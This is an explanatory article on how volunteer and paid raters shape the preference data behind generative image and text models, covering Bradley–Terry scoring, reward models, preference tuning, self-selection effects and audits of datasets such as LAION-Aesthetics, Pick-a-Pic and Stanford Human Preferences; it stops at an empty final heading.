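# Self-selected users as the source of preference data for generative models

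## How people's choices train generative models

Generative models, the programs that write text or make pictures on request, learn part of their behaviour from records of what people liked. Some of those people are volunteers. Before releasing version 8 of its image generator, Midjourney invited its users to a rating page, where they saw two pictures side by side and pressed 1 for the left or 2 for the right. The instructions, posted as Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!*, asked them to pick the more beautiful picture by personal taste. The company kept collecting ratings after the release and told users in *V8.1 Updates* that these were helping to improve version 8.2. In its launch note for that version, *Version 8.2*, it thanked them for making it possible. The ratings went into a product that had nearly 21 million users as of September 2024, according to a copyright complaint against the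 company reported in IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025).

People who volunteer their choices may have different tastes from everyone else, and training can carry those tastes to all the other users of a model and to people who merely come across its outputs. Training on choices can also make outputs more alike, sometimes for reasons unrelated to who the raters were. Knowing how a click changes a model helps to tell these effects apart.

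### From a choice to a score

Preference data are records of the outputs people chose, rated or reacted to, and developers use them to train or rank generative models. A rater is anyone, paid or unpaid, whose choice, score, vote or reaction enters such a dataset. A record usually contains a prompt, two outputs and a label for the preferred one. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered more than half a million of these records for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web app. The user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt.

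Other products collect a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 5, but training usually relies on comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason in *Chatbot Arena*. Their public website lets visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and it is hard to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard. Asking them which answer is better avoids this problem.

A pile of pairwise choices still has to become something a model can train towards. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each output a single score, r, and ties the scores to the chance of winning:

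P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two outputs, A and B, each win half the time if their scores are equal. A wins about 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher than B's, and about 88% if it is 2 points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the win rates. To fit the formula, a statistician adjusts the scores until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

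Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots using one score for each, but training requires a score for any output, including those no person has judged. Developers therefore build a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to predict how much people will like an output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe for text. Developers often start from a copy of the language model, add a layer that returns one number, and train it to make −log σ(r_w − r_l) small, where r_w is the score of the chosen answer, r_l is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. This penalty is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

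The formula has no term for who made the choice. Suppose A wins 73% of its contests with B. Everybody might lean mildly towards A, or 73% of people might always want A and the other 27% always want B. Both situations produce a score gap of about 1, so nobody can tell from the scores which one held.

### From a score to a tuned model

Preference tuning is further training that makes a generative model produce outputs a reward model or preference dataset favours. Left to chase reward alone, a model may drift into outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a number β. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off. For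 a given prompt,

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y, π(y) is the probability after ideal tuning, and the sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. Tuning in this ideal form only reweights. An output that the original model could never produce stays impossible, however much people would have loved it.

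β sets how closely the tuned model stays to the original. Take two outputs that the original model produces equally often. At β = 1 the tuned model produces them in the same proportion as the raters' choices, 73 to 27 in the example above; below 1 it exaggerates the split, and as β approaches zero the lower-scoring output all but disappears. Real training only approximates this ideal. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the choices themselves, but it aims at the same solution.

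A tuned model's unusual preferences may have any of three causes. The raters may have been unusual people, the single score per output may have hidden a real disagreement among raters, or a low β may have turned a slight preference into a near-certainty. The last would happen even with raters drawn at random from all of humanity. A larger or better sample of raters helps with the first cause but can leave the other two unchanged.

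### The filters of self-selection

Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to give ratings, how often, and on what. It begins with who uses the product. Kirstain and colleagues publicised their app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and required a Gmail or Discord account, so they recruited widely but did not cover the whole population.

Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and they can be rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, these developers had about 36,000 turns of conversation with the assistant and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues think the developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, gives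 a similar explanation, that a click does almost nothing for the task at hand, and describes such labels as reliable but sparse.

Two hundred turns chosen at random would give a reasonable picture of all 36,000, but users choose when to click. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that used thumbs data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes the people who click as a self-selected subset and cautions that they may react mostly to answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. This is plausible, though no measurement supports it. If it is true, the ratings are what statisticians call missing not at random, meaning that whether a rating is missing depends on the reaction it would have recorded. The collected ratings can then be misleading even if each person rates honestly.

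The number of ratings per person matters too, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit counts choices and ignores how many people made them. One enthusiast with a thousand ratings has as much influence as a hundred users with ten each. According to Midjourney's help page *Complete Tasks*, the 2,000 most active raters of the day each earn an extra hour of fast computing time, which only subscribers can use. Kirstain and colleagues instead capped each user at 1,000 interactions, though they raised the cap from time to time.

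Users also decide what the ratings are about. Chatbot Arena supplies no prompts, so its votes cover whatever visitors ask, and as of January 2024 77% of the conversations were in English. Image prompts can be narrower still. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) report in *Human Preference Score v2* that around 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts people had written for image generators, contained the name of one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contained "artstation", a website where artists show their work. They also found that prompts repeated more than 50 times made up 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues had partly allowed for this by giving examples with common prompts less weight when they trained their reward model, but this weighting doesn't correct for who chose to take part.

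Finally, people's choices may depend on the wording of the question. On Midjourney's rating page, users picked the more beautiful picture. In another task on the same site, they choose the image that deserves a place on its public Explore page, and the same person might well answer the two differently. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better answer or press "tie" or "both are bad". The layout and answer options can also affect the results. Kirstain and colleagues tried showing four images without a tie option, two without one, and two with one, and kept the last because it brought more engagement and more agreement among raters. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls interface design more of an art than a science, since few people have studied how small changes affect users.

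The effects of successive filters multiply. For example, two groups of equal size might have different tastes, with members of the first twice as likely to use the product, twice as likely to rate once they use it, and leaving twice as many ratings each. The first group would then supply eight of every nine ratings, even though each filter favors it only two to one. A filter distorts the result only if it is correlated with preference.

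### Whom the ratings should stand for

Whether eight in nine is a fault depends on the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the data are supposed to represent. These could be the raters, all users, the general public, or everyone the outputs affect. A company that wants to keep its keenest subscribers happy may be content with their ratings. The same ratings would be a poor guide to what newspaper readers, most of whom have never opened the app, want from illustrations.

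OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an unusually open account of whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, an early tuned model. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, supplied the ratings. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, who also wrote the contractors' instructions. The prompts came from customers, whom OpenAI admitted for most of the project from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Those customers have their own users, who may want different things. For example, a business may prefer a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The model also affects people who never use it. The paper claims only that the method can fit a model to a specific group, and it states that this group is not necessarily the right one.

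The claim that a sample is unrepresentative can be true or false only if it specifies the population the sample should represent. Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might accurately reflect the preferences of Google's developers and still be useless for predicting what a beginner wants from a coding assistant.

### The case for volunteers

Advocates of volunteer ratings argue that the person who typed the prompt knows what picture they had in mind, while a hired rater has to guess. To test how well outsiders guess, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the original users had chosen, with half credit where a tie was involved. The outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for a reward model trained on users' choices. Kirstain et al. take this as a sign that outsiders lack the user's context and intent. This is fair evidence,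 but differences in taste would also lower the outsiders' score.

The argument for using users' own preferences may be stronger for text. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that people now ask chatbots about subjects that hired annotators may know nothing about. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to their question and records which one they prefer, so the person who asked also judges the answers.

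Volunteers are also numerous and cheap. Between April 2023 and January 2024, Chatbot Arena collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, who got free use of more than 50 models in return. Lambert puts a smaller contract for paid preference data at around $500,000, and says that teams can spend millions on data that never goes into a final model. Volunteers are also not paid by the click, so they have no reason to hurry.

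That last advantage is fragile. Kirstain and colleagues had to ban users who made judgments implausibly fast. In *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, Midjourney brought back free computing hours for top raters and warned that people could lose their accounts for using bots or pressing buttons at random. The argument from knowledge also has gaps. Midjourney's rating page for version 8 used random prompts from the community, so the person choosing was usually not the person who had wanted the picture.

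Volunteers also have no obligation to be careful. Cai and Li note that one standard check, slipping in questions with known answers, fails when users write their own prompts. They propose drawing the two answers from models of unequal strength. An attentive user should favour the stronger model about as often as people in general do, while a careless user's choices will drift towards fifty-fifty, so the developer can drop careless users. However, this method can't distinguish a careless user from one who truly likes the weaker model's style half the time.

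### Paid annotators and recruited samples

When raters are paid, the employer does much of the selecting. Wu and colleagues, who distrust anonymous web users because nobody can check their backgrounds, hired 57 contractors and published their sex, age and education: 32 were women and 25 were men, and 37 were aged 25 to 35. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, 61% were hired, and checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the work. These steps make the raters' backgrounds visible and their care easier to verify, but they don't make the 57 people representative of a population. Screening for agreement, as OpenAI did, can also remove some of the disagreement that a survey is meant to record.

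A recruited sample is made up of people researchers invite to take part, usually for pay and often to fill quotas by age, sex or country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which a labelling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. They were told to follow their own opinions and no outside rubric, which brings the task closer to what a volunteer does. Participation still varied a good deal, with a median of 26 conversations per person and a long tail of people who completed many more.

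## Who supplied the ratings

Volunteer raters are less well documented than paid ones, whose employers keep lists of them. Information about volunteers comes from dataset papers, chat logs, occasional surveys, and data cards, which are short descriptions that developers publish with their files. These sources usually show how many raters there were and which platform or community they came from. They less often show how evenly the raters shared the work, and they rarely give the raters' ages or where they lived.

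### The three crowds behind the LAION predictor

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI. He built the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a small model that predicts the score from 1 to 10 that people would give a picture. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes running it on 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained its first version on those. The ratings behind the predictor therefore shaped Stable Diffusion before any preference tuning began. Tuning mostly reweights what a model can already produce, so it may be hard to bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed.

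The ratings came from three groups. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) pieced together who the raters were from blog posts, code repositories and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explained his work.

Photographers supplied the largest set, Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA). It comes from dpchallenge.com, where members enter photographs in contests and score one another's entries. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) copied about 255,000 photographs from the site along with their scores. Each photograph had between 78 and 549 scores, with an average of 210. In *AVA*, they describe the voters as hundreds of amateur and professional photographers "with a practiced eye". They valued the scores as a record of how hobbyists and professionals see photographs, a more modest aim than measuring what the public likes.

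The photographers were also judging something different from what the predictor is supposed to estimate. Each contest has a theme, such as "Skyscape", and members judge how well an entry fits it. Murray and colleagues found that contests on gloomy themes had low scores, averaging about 4.8 for both "Despair" and "Fear". A model trained on the raw averages might give a sad picture a lower score because of its subject, no matter who voted. Members could also choose which contests to vote in, and four of the five contests with the most votes per photograph were for pictures of nudes or lingerie.

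The second set, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, has many pictures but very few ratings for each. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, wrote a bot for the chat service Discord and shared it in AI art communities. Members typed prompts and scored the resulting pictures from 1 to 10. Pressman published the code under the name JD-P on the page *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, where he said the ratings were for training models that would steer generated pictures towards human preferences. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports that the bot's users made more than 238,000 pictures and left over 176,000 ratings, and that they agreed to put all of it in the public domain.

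Those ratings came from only 294 people, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of them, according to Taylor and colleagues. Those 50 averaged about 3,100 ratings each, and everybody else averaged about 90. In the data card, Pressman described the raters as largely WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts. He expected their ratings to "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". He hadn't surveyed them, so this is a guess, though he knew the community.

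For the third set, LAION-Logos, 18 LAION volunteers scored pictures to make the predictor work better on images containing text. Taylor and colleagues had trouble finding the set. They searched LAION's Discord server and found an unlisted video that led them to the files. The files came with one sentence of explanation, and the researchers could not identify the volunteers.

Each group's influence depended on how Schuhmann combined the datasets. He averaged the scores for each picture and included every dataset once, so a photograph with 200 votes counted as one training example, the same as a Discord picture with a single rating.

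| Set | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Share of all ratings | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210.1 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 0.3% | 34% |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 0.1% | 6% |

One Discord rating carried as much weight as about 175 votes by photographers. Because so few pictures in the Simulacra set had a second rating, its fifty most active users contributed ratings for nearly 30% of the examples used to train the predictor.

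Schuhmann chose this mix by taste, explaining in the video that including each dataset once had looked best to him. Other versions of the model predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he kept a simple linear one because he found its ranking of LAION's pictures the most appealing. He seems to have thought of the predictor as a first attempt, and he asked for volunteers to rebuild the training data because he had lost some of the code. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a replacement as of January 2026.

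The averaging discarded the spread of votes for each photograph, which AVA had kept. Murray and colleagues published it in full because they thought an average hides how far people disagree. One entry for a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale, but its votes were unusually scattered. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. Photographs that split the voters tended to be unconventional in style or subject. Averaging would also have hidden disagreement within a perfectly representative crowd.

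### Choices made inside image apps

Users of image generators also reveal preferences without scoring images. For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the chat history of a channel on the Stable Foundation Discord server, where people used a bot to run Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, and the bot usually replied with four pictures. Users who wanted the bot to refine one sent it back with the prompt. The researchers treated the picture the user sent back as preferred over the others. The resulting dataset, now known as Human Preference Dataset v1, has 25,205 choices by 2,659 people.

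Nobody contributed more than 267 of those choices, or about 1%, so the dataset depends much less on a few enthusiasts than Pressman's did. Its users also judged pictures they had requested themselves. It is less clear what their choices mean, because someone who asks for refinements may be picking the most promising draft, which may not be the picture they like best as it stands.

Pick-a-Pic collected explicit choices on a larger scale. By the time Kirstain and colleagues described the dataset, 6,394 users of their web app had produced 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts. The average user supplied 152 rankings, but the work could have been shared very unevenly. Under the original limit of 1,000 interactions per user, 969 people, or 15% of the users, could have supplied every ranking. The test set is more balanced than the training data. Kirstain and colleagues drew a thousand test prompts,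 each from a different user, and took one comparison per prompt, so a heavy user could dominate the training data but count only once in the test.

Little else is known about these users, whom the researchers recruited through social media. Although there were thousands of them, they may have judged only a narrow range of subjects, because their prompts were so repetitive.

*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) took its data from Civitai, a site where people share pictures and the customised models that made them. The dataset contains 4.9 million pictures, after safety filtering, from 57,245 users. About a third of those users had uploaded a LoRA, a small add-on that lets an image model produce a new style or subject, so the group was much more committed than typical users of image generators.

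The Civitai logs include emoji reactions, such as hearts and thumbs-ups, only as totals, so a researcher can't tell who gave them. The logs do link each picture to the person who made it, and Guo and colleagues use this history as a record of individual preferences. However, model makers posted about 1.7 million of the pictures to show off what their models could do, and these may reflect advertising more than the makers' tastes.

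To tune an image generator on the Civitai community's general preferences, Guo and colleagues grouped similar prompts and paired the pictures that scored highest and lowest on Human Preference Score v2, the reward model that Wu and colleagues had trained on the choices of their 57 contractors. Civitai's users supplied the prompts and pictures, but here too the winners didn't come from their reactions. They came from a model of the contractors' taste. Guo and colleagues report better results than with data from Pick-a-Pic, though they used the same score as one of their measures. Their result is good evidence that the pictures are useful for training, but it can't show that the tuned generator had learned what Civitai's users prefer.

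### What changes when raters are hired

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional annotation company. Candidates studied a guide and took a test, and the researchers rejected those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers' own and with other candidates'. Of those who passed, 95.8% had at least a college-level education. Over two months, these annotators ranked images for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 comparisons.

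Their rankings reflect a written guide as well as personal taste. They had to consider how well a picture matched the prompt, how realistic and pleasing it was, and whether it was harmful. The guide also included rules for conflicts between these criteria, such as ranking a less toxic picture above one that fitted the prompt better. Even with these rules and the screening of annotators, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of comparisons. Two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%, and random choices would agree about half the time.

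Even with hired raters, volunteers still determined the subject matter. Xu and colleagues took their prompts and pictures from DiffusionDB, whose contents came from the same Stable Foundation Discord server as Human Preference Dataset v1. The raters were graduates employed by a company, but they were judging pictures that Discord enthusiasts had thought of.

For Human Preference Dataset v2, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this influence. They had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences with fewer artists' names and style words. One prompt for the goddess Isis had combined high fantasy, two named artists, a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism, and the rewritten version describes only a regal image of the goddess. About a quarter of the training prompts came from captions of everyday photographs rather than DiffusionDB. The drawback is that raters judged many pictures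 against sentences that no user had written.

Fifty labellers made the dataset's 798,090 choices, and 7 more contractors checked the work. That is almost 16,000 choices per labeller, roughly a hundred times the average for a Pick-a-Pic user. The choices were not all separate judgements, because a person who ranks four pictures settles six pairs at once. They came from about 111,500 rankings. In the training portion, a single person ranked each group of pictures.

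Ten people ranked each group of pictures in the test portion, so we can see where personal taste matters. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a weaker generator, but 65.2% of the time when the pictures came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Almost any attentive person could have labelled the easy comparisons. Who the rater is matters more when the pictures are close in quality, as they often are when a developer is choosing between two versions of a good model. Some of the disagreement may be plain carelessness, however.

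### Votes borrowed from forums

For text, researchers had a huge store of preferences before chatbots became popular, because forum members vote on each other's answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made 5.8 million training pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. On Reddit, the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one. On Stack Exchange, they scored an answer with at least zero upvotes as

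score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, the same as an unaccepted answer with 15. The asker's acceptance therefore counts as much here as eight upvotes from other users, which fits the argument that the person with the problem can best judge the solution.

Raw vote totals have a problem that comes from timing. The votes a comment collects depend on how many people see it as well as on how much they like it:

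expected votes = number of readers × share of readers who upvote

Suppose 1,000 people read an early comment and 5% upvote it, while 200 read a later one and 10% upvote it. The early comment gets 50 votes and the later one gets 20, even though readers of the later comment were twice as likely to upvote it. A preference pair based directly on these totals would wrongly train a model to prefer the early comment.

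The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) deals with this by including only pairs in which the preferred comment was posted later and still scored higher. It has 385,000 such pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*. Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, explains that the later comment had less visibility, so if it gained more support anyway, the community probably preferred it. In the example above, the early comment's lead of 50 to 20 is ambiguous, so SHP would exclude the pair. An older Reddit dataset, ELI5, did not use posting times this way, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

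The rule is sensible, but it relies on later comments having fewer readers. If a site shows high-scoring comments first, a late comment that picks up a few quick votes may rise to the top and end up with more readers than an earlier one. The rule also means that an excellent answer that arrived first and stayed ahead can never be the winner in an SHP pair. Because the winner is always the later comment, a model could in principle learn to favor traits typical of late comments, such as mentioning what others have already said.

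Besides timing, net scores hide how much voters disagreed. In SHP, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one, as *VPO* (2024) notes. A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes therefore scores 11, the same as one with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes, which split voters almost evenly. *VPO* also describes a convention of using at most five pairs from any post, so that posts with very many comments don't crowd out the rest. This limits the influence of a single discussion but not that of a person who votes often, because the totals don't show who cast each vote.

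Nobody can recover the voters' ages, countries or habits from the vote totals, so the forum's name is the best available clue to who they were. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes 10,000 pairs from each of 680 Reddit communities, about 6.8 million in all, and records which community each pair came from. *WorldPM* (2025) instead combines data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora to try to model what its title calls human preference. Three large forums cover more people than one, but they still leave out everyone who doesn't vote on forums.

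SHP remains in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on four of SHP's subject areas and evaluates them with SteamSHP, a preference model from the same Stanford project. Reddit's voters therefore supply the training data and also influence the grading. A model that learned a taste peculiar to Reddit would score higher for it, and the score would not reveal why.

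### Volunteers who wrote the conversations too

Unusually, OpenAssistant asked its volunteers who they were. The open project, in which LAION and Schuhmann also took part, aimed to give researchers the kind of data that companies keep private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote or rated messages in 35 languages. Some wrote the user's questions and the assistant's replies, while others ranked the replies and graded them for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. The project gathered 461,292 quality ratings.

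English and Spanish dominate the dataset, which reflects how contributors were recruited. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and they thank one of them, Carlos Santana. A few popular people can evidently change the make-up of a worldwide dataset by mentioning the project to their followers.

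The researchers posted a survey on the project's Discord channel and received 270 answers. Respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. Their education and familiarity with AI varied more. For 111 respondents, this was their first community project.

Those 270 people were 2% of the volunteers, and they selected themselves twice, first by joining the project and then by answering the survey. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the survey favoured people who used Discord and were active at the time. It is therefore a doubtful guide to the typical volunteer, though it may be a better guide to who produced the dataset, because active people also did more of the work. Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of power users had contributed a significant share, and they warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. The project had encouraged heavy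 participation with points, levels, and daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards.

The project told volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore their own beliefs, and not favour a reply for its length, which left less room for personal taste than the survey might suggest. It then merged several people's rankings into one using ranked pairs, a voting method that accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict them. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, and the third person's preference for B over A is lost. Young men still had plenty of influence over the content, since the volunteers chose the questions and wrote most of the answers.

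### How the records compare

| Dataset | Source of raters | Number of raters | Concentration of ratings | What is known of their background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Members of dpchallenge.com | Hundreds | Some contest themes drew far more votes | Amateur and professional photographers |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | AI-art communities on Discord | 294 | Top 50 gave 87.4% | Pressman's description, no survey |
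| LAION-Logos | LAION volunteers | 18 | All ratings from 18 people | Nothing |
| Human Preference Dataset v1 | Stable Foundation Discord | 2,659 | No one gave more than about 1% | Nothing |
| Pick-a-Pic | Web app, publicised on social media | 6,394 | Average of 152 each; limit of 1,000, later raised | Nothing |
| ImageGem | Civitai | 57,245 users; number who reacted unknown | Reactions available only as totals | A third had uploaded a custom model |
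| ImageReward | Annotation company | A hired team | Unknown | 95.8% college-educated |
| Human Preference Dataset v2 | Contractors | 57 | Almost 16,000 choices per labeller | Sex, age, education |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Voters in 18 Reddit communities | Unknown | Votes available only as totals | Nothing beyond the community |
| OpenAssistant | Online volunteers | Over 13,500 | A few power users gave a large share | Survey of 270: 89.1% male, median age 26 |

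The number of raters can mislead when a few people give most of the ratings. A common correction is the effective number of raters, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of all ratings that person i gave. The formula gives ten if ten people contribute equally, and close to one if one person gives nearly all the ratings. For Simulacra Aesthetic Captions it gives at most 65, which assumes that the top fifty raters all gave the same number of ratings as one another, and likewise for the rest. If people's tastes differ, an average over those 294 raters is about as sensitive to individual quirks as an average over 65 people who contributed equally.

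By the same formula, the 57 contractors behind Human Preference Dataset v2 count for at most 57. Paid raters may be more careful and easier to describe, but on this measure the dataset is no broader than Pressman's. Pick-a-Pic and Human Preference Dataset v1 are probably broader than both. Adding volunteers would reduce the influence of individual quirks on a dataset, but it would not correct for a taste that all the volunteers share.

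### Unusual people, ordinary preferences

An unusual crowd need not have unusual preferences. Suppose that the population has two groups and the only thing wrong with a sample is that it contains too many people from the first. The error in the sample's average preference is then

error = (first group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (first group's preference − second group's preference)

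Suppose that men gave 89.1% of the ratings, the survey figure for OpenAssistant, but make up half the population. If 60% of both men and women prefer answer A, the error is zero. If 60% of men and 50% of women prefer it, the sample puts support for A at 58.9% when the true figure is 55%, an error of about four percentage points. With a gap of 40 points between men and women, the error would be almost 16 points.

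Dataset papers and data cards can at best supply the first bracket. Filling in the second requires collecting ratings of the same outputs from both groups. The answer will probably vary by question. Photographers and other people may well agree that a badly blurred portrait is worse than a sharp one, but disagree about an abstract photograph that breaks the rules of composition.

Sex, age and country may also be the wrong traits to check. People who spend their free time scoring generated pictures might differ from others of the same age and sex because of their interest in the activity. A sample that matched the census could still consist entirely of enthusiasts, and the 57 contractors, though few and mostly young, could have very typical tastes.

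The guessing tests in some dataset papers do not establish whether enthusiasts and outsiders prefer different pictures. For Human Preference Dataset v1, Wu and colleagues found that people trying to pick out the original user's choice succeeded 42.0% of the time, against 26.1% for random guessing. Different tastes and missing context could both have lowered the score, as in the similar test for Pick-a-Pic. People in the same group also disagree about pictures, as the ImageReward annotators did on about a third of their comparisons. To establish a difference between the groups, a test would have to show that outsiders disagree with enthusiasts more often than enthusiasts disagree with one another.

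Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, drew a stronger conclusion from much the same records. He argues that most raters are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote, and that the rating systems perpetuate their taste. He proposes collecting ratings from people in the Global South and from people who don't use image generators, or even computers. His description of the raters fits the Discord communities, Pick-a-Pic and Civitai, but it fits dpchallenge.com less well, since its members voted about a decade before Stable Diffusion existed. His claim about taste may also be right, but testing it requires the comparison he proposes, in which enthusiasts and other people score the same pictures.

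## What models trained on these ratings favour

Researchers can study a rating crowd's influence by auditing the reward models trained on its choices to find what raises a picture's score. The simplest method is to score a large collection of pictures and compare the scores of different kinds. Because different kinds of picture differ in many ways at once, some researchers instead edit one feature, such as the age of a face, and record how the score changes. Others optimize an image generator to raise the score and observe how its pictures change.

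An audit shows what the reward model favours, and the raters are only one influence on that. A model may score city views highly because its volunteers had unusual tastes, because nearly everybody likes city views, or because its training data contained good pictures of cities and poor pictures of other subjects.

### Landscapes, portraits and city streets

Taylor and colleagues traced who had rated the training pictures for the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, and also used the predictor to examine three collections. The largest was the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, about 1.2 billion web pictures that had English captions and a predictor score of 4.5 or higher. They compared pictures above and below a score of 6.5, which computer vision researchers often use as the cut-off for high quality. About 625,000 pictures, or one in 1,900, pass that cut-off.

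They first looked at the captions, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log(share of high-scoring pictures with the word in their captions / share of all pictures with it)

A word with a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero is as common in high-scoring captions as in captions overall. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in the most high-scoring captions, 15,706. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared in high-scoring captions less often than chance would predict. "Gay" appeared in 102 of these captions, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians did better than those mentioning Jews or Muslims.

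Captions are a rough guide to who is in a picture. Words for Asian and African people did better than "Caucasian" or "European", but Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention that someone is white. "White" did appear in 9,617 high-scoring captions, though it also describes things such as walls and wedding dresses. Different words may also go with different kinds of photograph. If "woman" often captions a studio portrait and "gay" a news picture, the predictor could be responding to the lighting.

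Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. No image from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5.

Taylor and colleagues see in this an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white Western tastes. They also note that the predictor gives flat pictures higher scores than three-dimensional objects, which could explain part of the result. Judging by the median scores, it could explain a large part. European paintings had a median of 5.73, but European sculpture and decorative arts had 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, which is also part of the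 Western canon, had the lowest median, 4.29. A fairer test for cultural bias would compare flat works with flat works, such as Persian miniatures with European watercolours.

The third collection, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, is closer to this, since it is mostly Western painting from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the works but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. One of Picasso's 762 works and none of Dalí's 479 did, compared with 208 of 214 by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar subjects.

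Cortès and Blanchard may account for much of the cityscapes' success. About 11.7% of cityscapes scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 3.8% of landscapes. If all of the two painters' works count as cityscapes, removing them lowers the cityscape figure to 3.9%. The gap between realistic and abstract art doesn't depend on them in the same way.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. That fits its training data, which was 60% photographs, but it doesn't show that the photographers who scored them had unusual tastes. Training on so many photographs might have produced a similar model whoever scored them, and many people who have never entered a photography contest would choose a Paris street over a cubist still life.

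### How people rank attractive faces

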